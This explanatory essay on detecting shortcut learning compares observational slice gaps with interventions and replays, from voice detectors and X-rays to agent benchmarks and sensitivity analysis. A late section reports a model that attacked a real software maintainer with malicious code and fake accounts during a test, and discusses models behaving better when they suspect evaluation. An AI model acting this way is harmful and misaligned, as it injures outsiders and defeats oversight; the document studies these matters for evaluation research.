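All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the 289 claims whose text gave away the result than on the other 839. The exception, which used only single words, did about one point worse on the 289. Watson and colleagues suggest that it missed giveaways such as "claimant failed to" because they are informative only as whole phrases.

The controlled tests used a simple model that weighs 5,000 three-word phrases. Another language model, DeepSeek, picked 200 of these phrases as likely to reveal the outcome.

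| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the phrases available | 62.27 |
| Model trained on the 200 revealing phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Original model, with the 200 phrases masked in the test claims | 60.85 |
| New model, trained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |

A model trained on only the 200 leaked phrases scores 56.07, yet masking those phrases lowers the original model's score by only 1.42 points. The first result measures how well the phrases work on their own, while the second measures how much the original model loses when it still has the other 4,800 phrases. A text that says the respondents failed to do something is likely to contain other wording that supports the same prediction, which the model can use instead.

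The average also dilutes the fall, because about three quarters of the claims did not give away the result. If Macro-F1 behaved like accuracy and the whole fall came from the leaky claims, the model would have lost about 5.5 points on those. But 1.42 points is a small change in a test of this size. If it were a fall in accuracy, it would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims.

The list of phrases is another source of doubt. A law professor and a doctoral student each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's labels. They agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. Masking therefore probably left some giveaways in place and removed some legitimate information. One of the 200 phrases is "unauthorised deduction from", which could come from the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. If such claims win more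 often than others, the phrase is useful evidence that was available before the decision. Some of the 56.07 may come from phrases like this.

The model scored 61.62 without the phrases, which suggests that it can do nearly as well using only the rest of the text. But that text may still contain hints of the decision that neither DeepSeek nor the annotators noticed.

In this case, the gap and the masking test point in the same direction. Watson and colleagues ran the masking test on only one model, so the study cannot show how closely the two agree across models. For example, we don't know whether the single-word classifier, which showed no positive gap, would have performed worse with the phrases masked.

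### Voices

Banks and other organisations use software to tell real voices from artificial ones. Researchers have long suspected that some of these detectors rely on the silence before and after the speech, because it often differs between human and computer-generated recordings.

Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, combine intervention and observation in one framework. They examine how the training and test data affect a classifier's scores, without looking inside the classifier. They then analyse the scores with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that separates influences common to all the data from differences between groups. In voice data, for example, this model can estimate the effect of added noise while accounting for some speakers always getting higher scores. They apply the framework to detecting artificial voices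 and verifying speakers' identities.

In the observational step of *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) examined the data, not the model. They took eleven measurements of each recording and calculated how much the distribution of each measurement differed between real and artificial voices. In a standard collection from 2019, measurements of the non-speech intervals strongly separated the two groups in both the training and test recordings. This shows that a shortcut is available, but not which detectors use it, because the result is the same for every detector trained on those recordings.

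For the intervention, they added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of the test recordings. They measured the detection cost, which combines the two kinds of error, and reported the change relative to the original cost:

relative change = (cost after − cost before) / cost before.

Rubio and colleagues contrast two detectors trained on the same recordings. Training for the first included trimming silence and adding background noise, echoes and other variations, while training for the second used only a simpler form of added noise. When the artificial recordings had silence at the start, the relative change was 0.49 for the first detector and 63.73 for the second. The researchers conclude that detectors trained with trimmed silence no longer depend on silence.

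Multiplying out the costs gives a less dramatic picture:

| Detector and test recordings | Cost before | Relative change | Cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler training, 2019 | 0.004 | 63.73 | about 0.26 | about 0.25 |
| Trimmed silence, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Simpler training, 2021 | 0.302 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Trimmed silence, 2021 | 0.442 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

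The relative change for the simpler detector is very large mainly because its original cost was almost zero. In absolute terms, its cost on the 2019 recordings rose about two and a half times as much as the other detector's, not a hundred times as much. On the 2021 recordings, the two detectors' costs rose by similar amounts. Training with trimmed silence seems to have reduced the dependence without removing it, though the other variations in that training may account for some of the reduction.

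The evidence that the simpler detector responds to silence is still strong. When Rubio and colleagues also added silence to the real recordings, the relative change was almost the same, 63.07, so the extra cost must have come from artificial voices that the detector now classified as real. The test could be weaker if the researchers shortened the recordings after adding four seconds of silence at the start, because the detectors take in about four seconds of sound and would have received almost no speech. But adding silence at the end, which would leave the opening speech in place, also raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.18.

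The observational step therefore identified the right feature, and the intervention showed that detectors trained on the same recordings depended on it to different degrees. Neither step compared a detector's performance on matched slices. A tester could do that by sorting the recordings by their natural pauses, which would show whether the performance gap between slices ranks the detectors in the same order as the intervention did.

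### Why these studies give no error rate

Observed gaps and controlled tests often agree about whether a feature matters. They agreed on gender in the face classifiers and on the revealing phrases in the tribunal claims. Covering the people in racket photographs confirmed what the gap had suggested. Weng and colleagues' test with edited X-rays also agreed with the chest-drain gap, though the two results came from different networks. The two methods disagreed most clearly about whether skin colour matters. For reward models, they disagreed mostly about the size of the effect, and the naive estimate was too large for some attributes and too small for others.

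A percentage calculated from these results would be misleading. Most of these researchers were introducing a new method, and a new method looks most useful where the old one fails. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose a benchmark in which they had reason to suspect a confounder. Reber and colleagues added the confounder to their artificial tests themselves, so those tests show that the naive estimate can fail, but not how often it does.

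The count would also depend on how disagreement is defined. The face study could be classed as an agreement, a disagreement or partly both. For length, the two methods agree on whether the reward model responds at all but disagree on whether the response is large enough to need fixing. The controlled tests have faults too, such as the added earrings, so a disagreement does not always mean that the observed gap was wrong.

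These studies also provide little evidence about missed shortcuts. Measuring those requires running interventions on models that showed no gap, and most people have no reason to keep testing a model that has passed. A disagreement rate based only on flagged models would therefore include false flags but omit missed shortcuts.

Five comparisons are too few to estimate the rate of disagreement precisely. Even in a random sample, two disagreements out of five would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 85% for the true rate.

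## What makes an intervention or a replay controlled?

A tester can change a feature on purpose and still run a confounded test, as happened with the generated faces that gained earrings along with a new gender. The editing in an intervention can introduce confounders, whereas those in a slice comparison are already present in the examples.

In an invented example, a tester suspects that a model takes a shortcut on multiple-choice questions by favouring long options. The right option is often the longest because question writers tend to add qualifications to make it strictly true. The tester shortens the right option in 200 questions and runs the model again. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

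Those 12 points measure dependence on length only if the shortening changed nothing else that matters. Cutting words can make an option vaguer or false. "All metals except mercury are solid at room temperature" is wrong without "except mercury", and a model would be right to reject the shortened version. The tester has to check that the right answer is still right after each edit. This check is needed even if the tester only counts changed outputs, because a model should change its output when the right answer changes.

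The edited question should also look like one the model could receive in ordinary use. If the tester replaced the deleted words with a row of Xs, the Xs themselves might change the model's answer.

Even a careful edit can disturb the model, and a placebo edit measures by how much. Here the tester could reword the right option without changing its length. If accuracy falls to 75%, rewording alone costs 5 points, and

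estimated effect = change after the edit − change after the placebo edit = −12 − (−5) = −7 points.

If the two kinds of rewording give different results on 15% of the questions, the margin of error on this estimate is about 5 points either way.

The subtraction works only if the placebo disturbs the model as much as the real edit does, so the placebo should alter about as many words in the same place. Plumb and colleagues used this kind of placebo when they put grey boxes over unrelated objects. RATE's double rewriting serves the same purpose for text.

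### Edits made by an image generator

Nobody can reword a photograph, so researchers increasingly use generative models to edit images. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built one for chest X-rays called RadCF. It treats an image as the product of some recorded causes and a remainder:

image = *f*(recorded causes, *u*).

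In most of the experiments, the recorded causes are the direction of the X-ray beam, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. The remainder, *u*, stands for everything else, such as the patient's build. To edit an X-ray, RadCF computes the *u* that would have produced it, changes one recorded cause, and generates a new image with the same *u*.

The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on the different variables are independent, which rules out a missing confounder. This assumption can fail for beam direction in X-rays. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, and from front to back through those too ill to leave their beds. Illness therefore affects both the beam direction and what else is in the picture. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, a generator trained on ordinary X-rays may learn to associate breathing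 tubes with front-to-back images, and may add a tube when asked to change only the beam direction.

Xing and colleagues check the edits in four ways. They ask the generator to change nothing and measure how far the result differs from the original, which is a placebo edit. They change a cause, change it back, and see whether the original returns. They use separate classifiers to test whether the requested cause changed and the others stayed the same. Finally, they measure how realistic the images look. For edits to the beam direction, the classifiers gave these results for RadCF and three other types of generator:

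| Generator | New beam direction recognised | Original sex still recognised | Original fluid status still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 97.6% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
| Diffusion model | 95.7% | 95.3% | 75.9% |
| Image-space flow | 98.4% | 93.1% | 76.2% |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.6% |

The first generator nearly always changed the beam direction, but in about a quarter of its images the classifier's prediction no longer matched the patient's original sex, so a model's response to those edits could be partly a response to sex. The last column is a concern for all four. If the model under test detects fluid, the edits must leave the fluid unchanged, but the classifier's prediction differs from the original label in at least 23% of the edited images. Some of those mismatches are probably the classifier's own errors, which the tester could estimate by running it on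 unedited images.

A missing confounder could go undetected by all of these checks. Suppose that the generator adds a breathing tube whenever it switches to the front-to-back view and removes it when switching back. Requesting no change leaves the image unchanged, and reversing the edit restores it. The edited image looks realistic because many real front-to-back images show tubes. The classifiers detect beam direction, sex, age and fluid, but not tubes. Xing and colleagues report that their edited images can help detect and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier, but a tester using such images still needs a radiologist to check for unintended changes.

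### Changing the training data

A tester can also change the training data and leave the test images unaltered. Weng and colleagues varied how many of the pneumothorax cases in the training data had drains, and Plumb and colleagues changed the training data for 13 pairs of objects. This method needs no image generator, so it leaves no editing marks in the images.

Changing the training data tests whether a correlation in the data makes this kind of training produce models that depend on the shortcut, while editing the input tests one finished model. A company that changed the training data to study a model it had already deployed would learn only what similar models tend to do.

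Training sets are also hard to change in only one respect. To make drains more common among the pneumothorax cases, a researcher has to add cases with drains or remove cases without them. In Weng and colleagues' most extreme training set, every pneumothorax case had a drain. The network could do badly on untreated cases because it relies on drains, or because its training set included no untreated cases. A gap between slices would not distinguish these explanations. Weng and colleagues could distinguish them because they also edited the test images, and adding a drain raised that network's predictions.

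Two networks trained on the same data can also show different gaps by chance, because they start from different random points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, and a researcher trains three networks on each of two datasets, the difference between the two average gaps has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing that margin requires more training runs, not more test images. Retraining on the same data and measuring how much the gap changes is the natural placebo.

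Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the training process and kept the data the same. They trained networks to predict a disease and the patient's age from shared layers, and varied how strongly the age task shaped those layers, so that the networks held different amounts of information about age. If a network performs unequally across age groups because it uses age as a shortcut, the inequality should rise and fall with the amount of age information. In some cases it did not, which suggests that the inequality had another source. The adjustment does not isolate age perfectly, because removing information about age may also remove information about signs of disease that become more common with age.

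### What an agent read and what it used

An *agent* is a language model that does a task by taking actions, such as opening files or sending emails, and reading the results. Each action affects what happens next, so a single run may contain dozens of points where it could have gone differently. Agents also leave detailed records of what they opened, but these records alone don't establish what the agents relied on.

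*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests agents that look for faults in databases. The researchers break one part of a working system, so they know the right answer, and give the agent only the symptom. In their running example, a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates, so a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million.

An agent can correctly name the exchange-rate table as the cause after inspecting the rates and payments and tracing how they feed the dashboard, or it can guess after reading only the revenue figure and a log. DataTrace scores the share of a reference path of evidence that each agent inspected, and calls a correct answer unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of that path. Seven proprietary models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported.

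This measure detects guesses well, but it can't show that the other answers came from the evidence. An agent can open the exchange-rate table, fail to notice the wrong date, and name the table anyway because exchange rates are a common source of problems. Kwok and colleagues write that coverage of the path is "not causal dependence on its nodes", and that agents may lose credit for reaching the answer by another valid route. Testing dependence would require changing what the table showed and rerunning the agent from that point.

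### Replaying a run with one action changed

Running a recorded case again in this way is called *counterfactual replay*. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it to test whether models can diagnose an agent's failures. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A second model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The replay then goes as follows:

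1. The software restores the shop to its state just before the chosen step, by starting from the beginning and repeating every recorded action.
2. It checks that every result matches the original record byte for byte. If the replay had already drifted from the record, a different ending would say nothing about the replacement.
3. It carries out the replacement action in place of the original one and adds the result to the agent's record.
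4. The same agent continues from there on its own, five separate times, because its choices vary from one attempt to the next.
5. The software repeats the procedure with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is therefore

share of continuations that succeed after the replacement − share that succeed after the original action.

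In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the refunds, but its email to the customer was missing something or incomplete. The 13 diagnosing models disagreed about where to step in:

| Proposed change | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
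| Look up a certain order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The third column shows why the placebo has to be at the same step as the replacement. Replaying step 43 sends the faulty email again, while replaying step 42 repeats a refund and lets the agent rewrite the email. In three of five replays from step 42, the agent got the email right without any help. A tester who judged a replacement at one step against the success rate from another would misjudge its effect.

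With only five continuations, the drop from three successes to none in the last row could easily be chance (p is about 0.17). Canale and Soulis therefore average over 62 failed runs. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, reached a causal repair of 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63.

Without a placebo, replay would inflate every score, because the agent can succeed on a second try even when its action is unchanged. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They had chosen runs in which the agent seldom recovered, but had tested recovery from only one point, just before its first irreversible action. After they subtracted the success rate of a second set of replays of the same action, the score was −0.6 points, close to the expected zero.

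The software also prevents the diagnosing model from passing messages to the agent by discarding free text, such as the reason for a refund, before carrying out the action. Otherwise, the model could write "check the policy memo" as the reason, and the agent might succeed because it read that advice.

A replacement still introduces one disturbance, because the agent continues from a record that contains an action it did not choose. The placebo replays the agent's own action, so it doesn't measure any effect of the action being unfamiliar. A harmless action from another model, such as opening an unrelated document, would be a stricter placebo.

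A repair can also succeed without undoing the original cause. For example, an agent may overlook a memo and issue the wrong refund thirty steps later. Correcting the refund makes the run succeed, but the agent still has not read the memo and could repeat the mistake on the next order.

Older benchmarks compare each diagnosis with a label marking the decisive step instead of using replay. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that always naming the last step agrees with the label 67% to 96% of the time on those benchmarks. This shortcut does much worse under replay. When Canale and Soulis forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to make its change at the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

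ReplayRCA could contain a shortcut. In a second test, a supervising model watches a run and may replace one action before it happens, without knowing how the run will end. All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. A supervisor could therefore do well by intervening whenever it recognised the weaker agents' style. Such a supervisor would interfere more often with the weaker agents' successful runs than with the stronger agent's. Canale and Soulis added more successful runs from the weaker agents and found the opposite. Supervisors interfered in 5 of 59 cases (8%) when a weaker agent was succeeding and 16 of 90 (18%) when the stronger one was.

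They conclude that the supervisors were judging the run and not its author. This slice comparison is reasonable evidence against the shortcut, but the successful runs of weak and strong agents may differ in other ways. A controlled version would rewrite the same run in another agent's style.

### Deleting a document

For search agents, an observational measure can differ greatly from the result of a replay. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. In one example, the agent has to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search finds a passage that says Linda Lingle was the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party. A model given only the question and this passage can't answer, but the agent needs her name for its next search, which finds the party.

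The usual way to score a document is to give it to a model with the question and see whether the answer improves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared this score with the effect of deleting the document. For 1,000 questions, they took each document the agent had read, removed it from the search results at that step, and replayed the rest of the run. They measured whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found fewer useful documents, and whether the agent needed more turns.

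Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between how useful a document looked and the effect of deleting it was −0.026, or practically zero. In 35.7% of observations, the document did not help a model that read only that document, but deleting it made the agent do worse.

The combined score is the sum of three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so quite different setbacks can count equally. The change in the answer score ranges from −1 to 1 and the change in the number of turns from −2 to 3, so one extra turn counts for 1/5, the same as a drop of 0.4 in the answer score (0.4/2). The 35.7% therefore includes documents whose deletion only made the agent slower.

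Random variation is the other difficulty. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made the agent always choose its most likely next word and ran everything on identical hardware, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make a language model perfectly repeatable. Any remaining variation would push the correlation towards zero and make documents with no effect appear to have positive or negative ones. Replaying runs with nothing deleted would measure this variation. Deleting a document also moves the ones below it up the list, which an agent might respond to, so deleting an irrelevant document would be a better control. Neither problem is likely to be large for most documents, because the median document had no effect on any of the three measures.

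As with redundant shortcuts, deletion can also understate how much a document mattered. If two documents both name Linda Lingle, removing just one changes nothing.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the result to the names that documents supply. Names that tended to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the Lingle example well, but the comparison is observational because they did not change the names. Replacing "Linda Lingle" with another name in the passage and replaying the search would test this explanation directly.

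### Sham edits and repair

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* how large the placebo effect can be. They tested an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. The agent picks out frames, has another model describe them, and answers from the descriptions. To test whether the answer depends on the frames, they scrambled them, which kept the overall mix of coarse and fine detail but made the contents hard to recognise. For comparison, they sent the intact frames through the same process again, which they call a sham.

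| What they ran again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only the final answering step, with the same descriptions | 17.7% |
| The whole process, with intact frames (sham) | 34.6% |
| The whole process, with scrambled frames | 63.9% |

Running the process again would alone be expected to produce more than half of the changes seen after scrambling. AlHamidi and colleagues attribute the difference of 29.3 points to destroying the content, and it barely varied across three repetitions of the experiment.

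The sham does not control for everything. Scrambled frames don't resemble anything in a real video, so the describing model may produce confusing text that changes the answer even when the agent would have ignored an ordinary frame. Swapping in real frames from an irrelevant part of the video would be more realistic.

An effect that is clear on average can still be very uncertain for a single question. With *k* replays of each kind, the variance of the difference is

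[*d*(1 − *d*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] / *k*

where *d* and *s* are the chances that the answer changes after scrambling and after the sham. For a question with the average rates and three replays of each kind, the standard error is 39 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 46 replays of each kind for every question.

AlHamidi and colleagues then used the test to try to correct the agent's mistakes. If scrambling changed an answer no more often than the sham did, they took this as a sign that the agent had not relied on the frames and gave the question to a second answering model. They did this for 538 of the 1,258 questions. Overall accuracy rose by 3.26 percentage points, a net gain of about 41 questions, so for most of the 538 the second attempt either made no difference or was offset by a mistake on another question.

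Using ten replays instead of three made the scores more precise, but the rule for choosing questions worked less well. Whether an answer depends on the frames does not determine whether a second attempt would correct it. If an agent finds the wrong scene and describes it faithfully, scrambling the frames will change its answer, but rereading them will not produce the right one. Another agent may ignore the frames and guess correctly, leaving nothing to repair. To find out whether a failure can be repaired, a tester has to try the repair and check the outcome, as ReplayRCA does.

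### Does a model behave better because it suspects a test?

Safety researchers often put a model in a situation where it could do something harmful and see what it does. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and researchers want to know whether this suspicion changes how the models behave. The easy check is to sort the transcripts by whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, then compare how often it misbehaved in each group. This makes suspicion a slice variable, so the comparison has the same weaknesses as other slice comparisons.

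Suppose that half the scenarios in a test look staged and half look natural. A model voices suspicion in 80% of the staged-looking scenarios and 20% of the natural-looking ones. It misbehaves in 5% of the staged-looking scenarios, because the harm there is obvious, and in 25% of the natural-looking ones. Suppose also that suspicion itself has no effect on behavior. The model will still misbehave in 9% of the transcripts with suspicion and 21% of those without, so it will seem to behave better when it suspects a test.

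Researchers usually run each scenario several times, so they can remove differences between scenarios as a confounder by comparing transcripts from the same scenario. They still would not know whether the model suspected a test before or after it made its decision. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, which puts the transcript in the wrong slice.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody and go ahead, while a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may hold back. If a tester puts both kinds of suspicion in one slice as "being tested", the two effects could cancel out.

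### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters whether suspicion or behaviour came first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. During the attack, it called the people it was targeting "personas".

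The transcript fits two explanations. The model may have attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, or it may have been set on attacking and called the maintainer simulated to justify doing so. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used replay to try to distinguish between these explanations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the responses to its actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.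 They ran 25 continuations for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, and separately asked the model what it thought of the attack.

The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said but did not stop it from attacking. With about four of them in the summary, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every continuation. The attacks became less frequent only after the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", when Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 continuations.

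These results are strong evidence that a sincere mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that an explicit prohibition failed three times, which is worrying, but the prohibition also reduced attacks far more than anything else they tried. With 25 runs in each condition, the 95% intervals for the attack rate are roughly 86% to 100% without the prohibition and 3% to 31% with it.

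The researchers also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as it continued the task, though the evidence did not support that claim. A slice of transcripts containing the claim would therefore include many attacks, partly because attacking leads the model to make it.

The replay is less controlled than ReplayRCA. The researchers could not restore the real internet to its earlier state, so they used a simulator's responses instead. Every condition used the same simulator, so the comparison between them is fair, but the simulator could have raised or lowered all the attack rates. The original summary also contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral words in every version, including the one without clarifications, so the experiment can't show how much the misleading words contributed to the original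 attack.

The timing of an edit also matters. In Anthropic's own replays, reported in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning about harm to real people, written into the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the developers were real raised the share in which it stopped only from 2% to 5%. AISI made its edits after the model had the malicious code ready, so its results agree with the second pair of figures. An intervention measures the effect only at the point in the run where it is made, and the effect a few steps earlier can be much larger.

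Replays can also hold the transcript fixed and change the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. This is a fairer comparison than having each model begin from scratch, because they all continue from the same point. But Mythos 5 produced the earlier steps, and a model might be less likely to continue another model's plan than its own.

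Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the newer models wrote this much more often. The newer models may have become safer, or better at recognising this kind of test, and the researchers say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

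Comparing the suspicious transcripts with the others would not settle this, for the reasons above. A tester could instead replay the same runs with a suspicion added to the model's reasoning or removed from it, and use an unrelated remark of similar length as the placebo. But removing the words may not remove the suspicion, so the tester should also change whatever prompted it. When Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated, it sometimes cited details that would be easy to change. One was a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though such a file is just as likely to mean that a human developer uses an assistant.

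## What can be concluded without an intervention?

Sometimes a slice comparison is the only test available. A tester can't reliably remove one question from what a trained model has learned, and a developer may have withdrawn a model, leaving only its recorded answers. Unedited examples are also the kind of input the model receives in use, whereas editing an image may leave marks that change the answer.

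Research on seat belts shows how much can be learned from a well-chosen comparison. People who wear belts may drive more cautiously, so their crashes may be milder, and records rarely include the speeds and forces involved. In 1986 Evans avoided this problem by comparing two people in the same car. *Differential effects and generic biases in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2006) gives the figures for crashes in which exactly one of the two people in front wore a belt and exactly one died. When only the passenger wore a belt, the driver died in 189 crashes and the passenger in 111. When only the driver wore one, the driver died in 153 and the passenger in 363. Whichever seat they were in, the unbelted person was more likely to die, although both people were in the same crash at the same speed.

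A tester could borrow this design by comparing two questions about the same passage, one with a hint and one without. This removes confounding from any property of the passage, even an unrecorded one, but not from properties of the questions themselves.

### When a matched gap equals an effect

A matched gap equals the effect under the two conditions given earlier: no unmeasured confounder, and comparable examples on both sides. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, add a third condition, consistency. For slices, it means that the recorded score of an example with the shortcut is its *M*(1), and that of an example without it is its *M*(0). Their proof takes three steps:

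E[*M*(1)] = Σ P(*x*) × E[*M*(1) | *X* = *x*]

= Σ P(*x*) × E[*M*(1) | *S* = 1, *X* = *x*]

= Σ P(*x*) × E[*M* | *S* = 1, *X* = *x*].

The first line averages over groups of examples with the same recorded properties *x*. The second requires the examples with the shortcut to be typical of their whole group, which is true if there is no unmeasured confounder. The third replaces *M*(1) with the recorded score, which requires consistency and some examples with the shortcut in every group. The same steps work for *M*(0), and subtracting one result from the other gives the matched gap.

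Consistency fails when a shortcut comes in several versions that affect the model differently. For example, "a person in the photograph" could mean a player holding the racket or a spectator in the distance, and a gap computed over a mix of the two doesn't measure the effect of either. Feder and colleagues point out that assigning the treatment at random doesn't solve this, so interventions have the same problem.

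A model tester, unlike an economist, knows that every confounder must be somewhere in the input or the answer key, because a model's output depends only on its input, apart from any randomness. But hardly any two real examples differ only in the shortcut. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) warns that comparable examples are especially hard to find with text. In practice, the tester matches on a shorter description of each example and has to assume that it covers the confounders. Pfohl and colleagues showed that which description is enough depends on how the data arose.

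For text, the tester must also decide which effect to estimate. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the effect of one attribute alone from its "natural" effect, which includes the effect of the wording that usually accompanies it. For example, long answers usually contain more information, so the natural effect of length includes the effect of the extra information. Shortcut dependence concerns the effect of the attribute alone. Estimating that effect from existing texts requires a good description of the rest of each text, and the estimate can be wrong if the description omits something important.

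### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A tester can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gap. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Suppose that a hidden property adds *d* points to the model's accuracy, by the same amount in both slices, and is more common in one slice by a proportion *p*. If the model ignores the shortcut and the slices are otherwise alike, then

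gap = *d* × *p*.

To explain away a gap of 12 points, a property with an effect of 30 points would have to be 40 percentage points more common in the slice with the shortcut. A property with an effect of 15 points would have to be 80 percentage points more common. A property with an effect of less than 12 points could not explain the whole gap alone, but several such properties could together.

*Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders* (VanderWeele and Arah, 2011) derives this rule from a more general formula and applies it to a study of heart patients. After adjusting for 74 recorded properties, 67% felt relief after bypass surgery and 36% after drug treatment. A hidden property that raised the chance of relief by 51.7 percentage points would have to be 60 points more common among the surgical patients to explain the whole 31-point difference. If it were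 only 30 points more common, about half the difference would remain.

The same subtraction applies to both ends of the confidence interval. If the interval around a 12-point gap runs from 6 to 18 points, a property with a 30-point effect needs to be only 20 percentage points more common in one slice than in the other to bring the lower end to zero.

The general formula also covers a property whose effect differs between the slices. If the tester wants the shortcut's effect among examples that have it, the relevant *d* is the property's effect when the shortcut is absent. This follows from the definition of the baseline difference.

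A sensitivity analysis is more reassuring when the confounder needed to explain the gap is less plausible. To explain the racket detector's whole gap of 45.4 points, a property that makes a 60-point difference would have to be 76 percentage points more common in photographs with people. "Someone is holding the racket in full view" might be such a property, even though that difference is large.

### Rosenbaum bounds

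*Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 1987) introduced a method for matched pairs that doesn't require the tester to assign a value to the hidden property. In each pair, one example has the shortcut. If matching has captured everything relevant, the two examples were equally likely to have it. The tester then supposes that a hidden property made one example up to Γ (gamma) times as likely as the other to have the shortcut, and calculates the largest p-value this could produce.

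Take 500 invented pairs. The model gets only the example with the shortcut right in 100 pairs and only the other example right in 40, so the gap is 60/500, or 12 points. The other 360 pairs carry no information about the direction of the gap. If the model ignores the shortcut, the worst case is that the example it gets right in each of the 140 pairs has a probability of Γ/(1 + Γ) of being the one with the shortcut:

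| Γ | Expected pairs favouring the shortcut, in the worst case | Largest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden bias) | 70 | below 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 84 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 93 | 0.13 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.8. A hidden property that nearly doubled the odds of containing the shortcut, and almost determined which example the model got right, could therefore explain the result.

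Whether 1.8 is reassuring depends on the subject. *Covariance Adjustment in Randomized Experiments and Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2002) suggests comparing the value with those from earlier studies. A very small hidden bias could explain the results of one study linking coffee to heart attacks, but even a large one could not explain the results of several studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Rosenbaum also warns that a sensitivity analysis measures the uncertainty due to hidden bias but "does not dispel that uncertainty".

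### E-values

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reducing the analysis to one number. The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded properties, to explain away an observed risk ratio RR. For an RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

One study found that babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were only breastfed. The E-value is 7.2, so a confounder such as smoking would need roughly sevenfold associations with both feeding and death to explain the whole result. The lower end of the confidence interval, a ratio of 1.8, has an E-value of 3.0. If one association is weaker than the E-value, the other has to be stronger.

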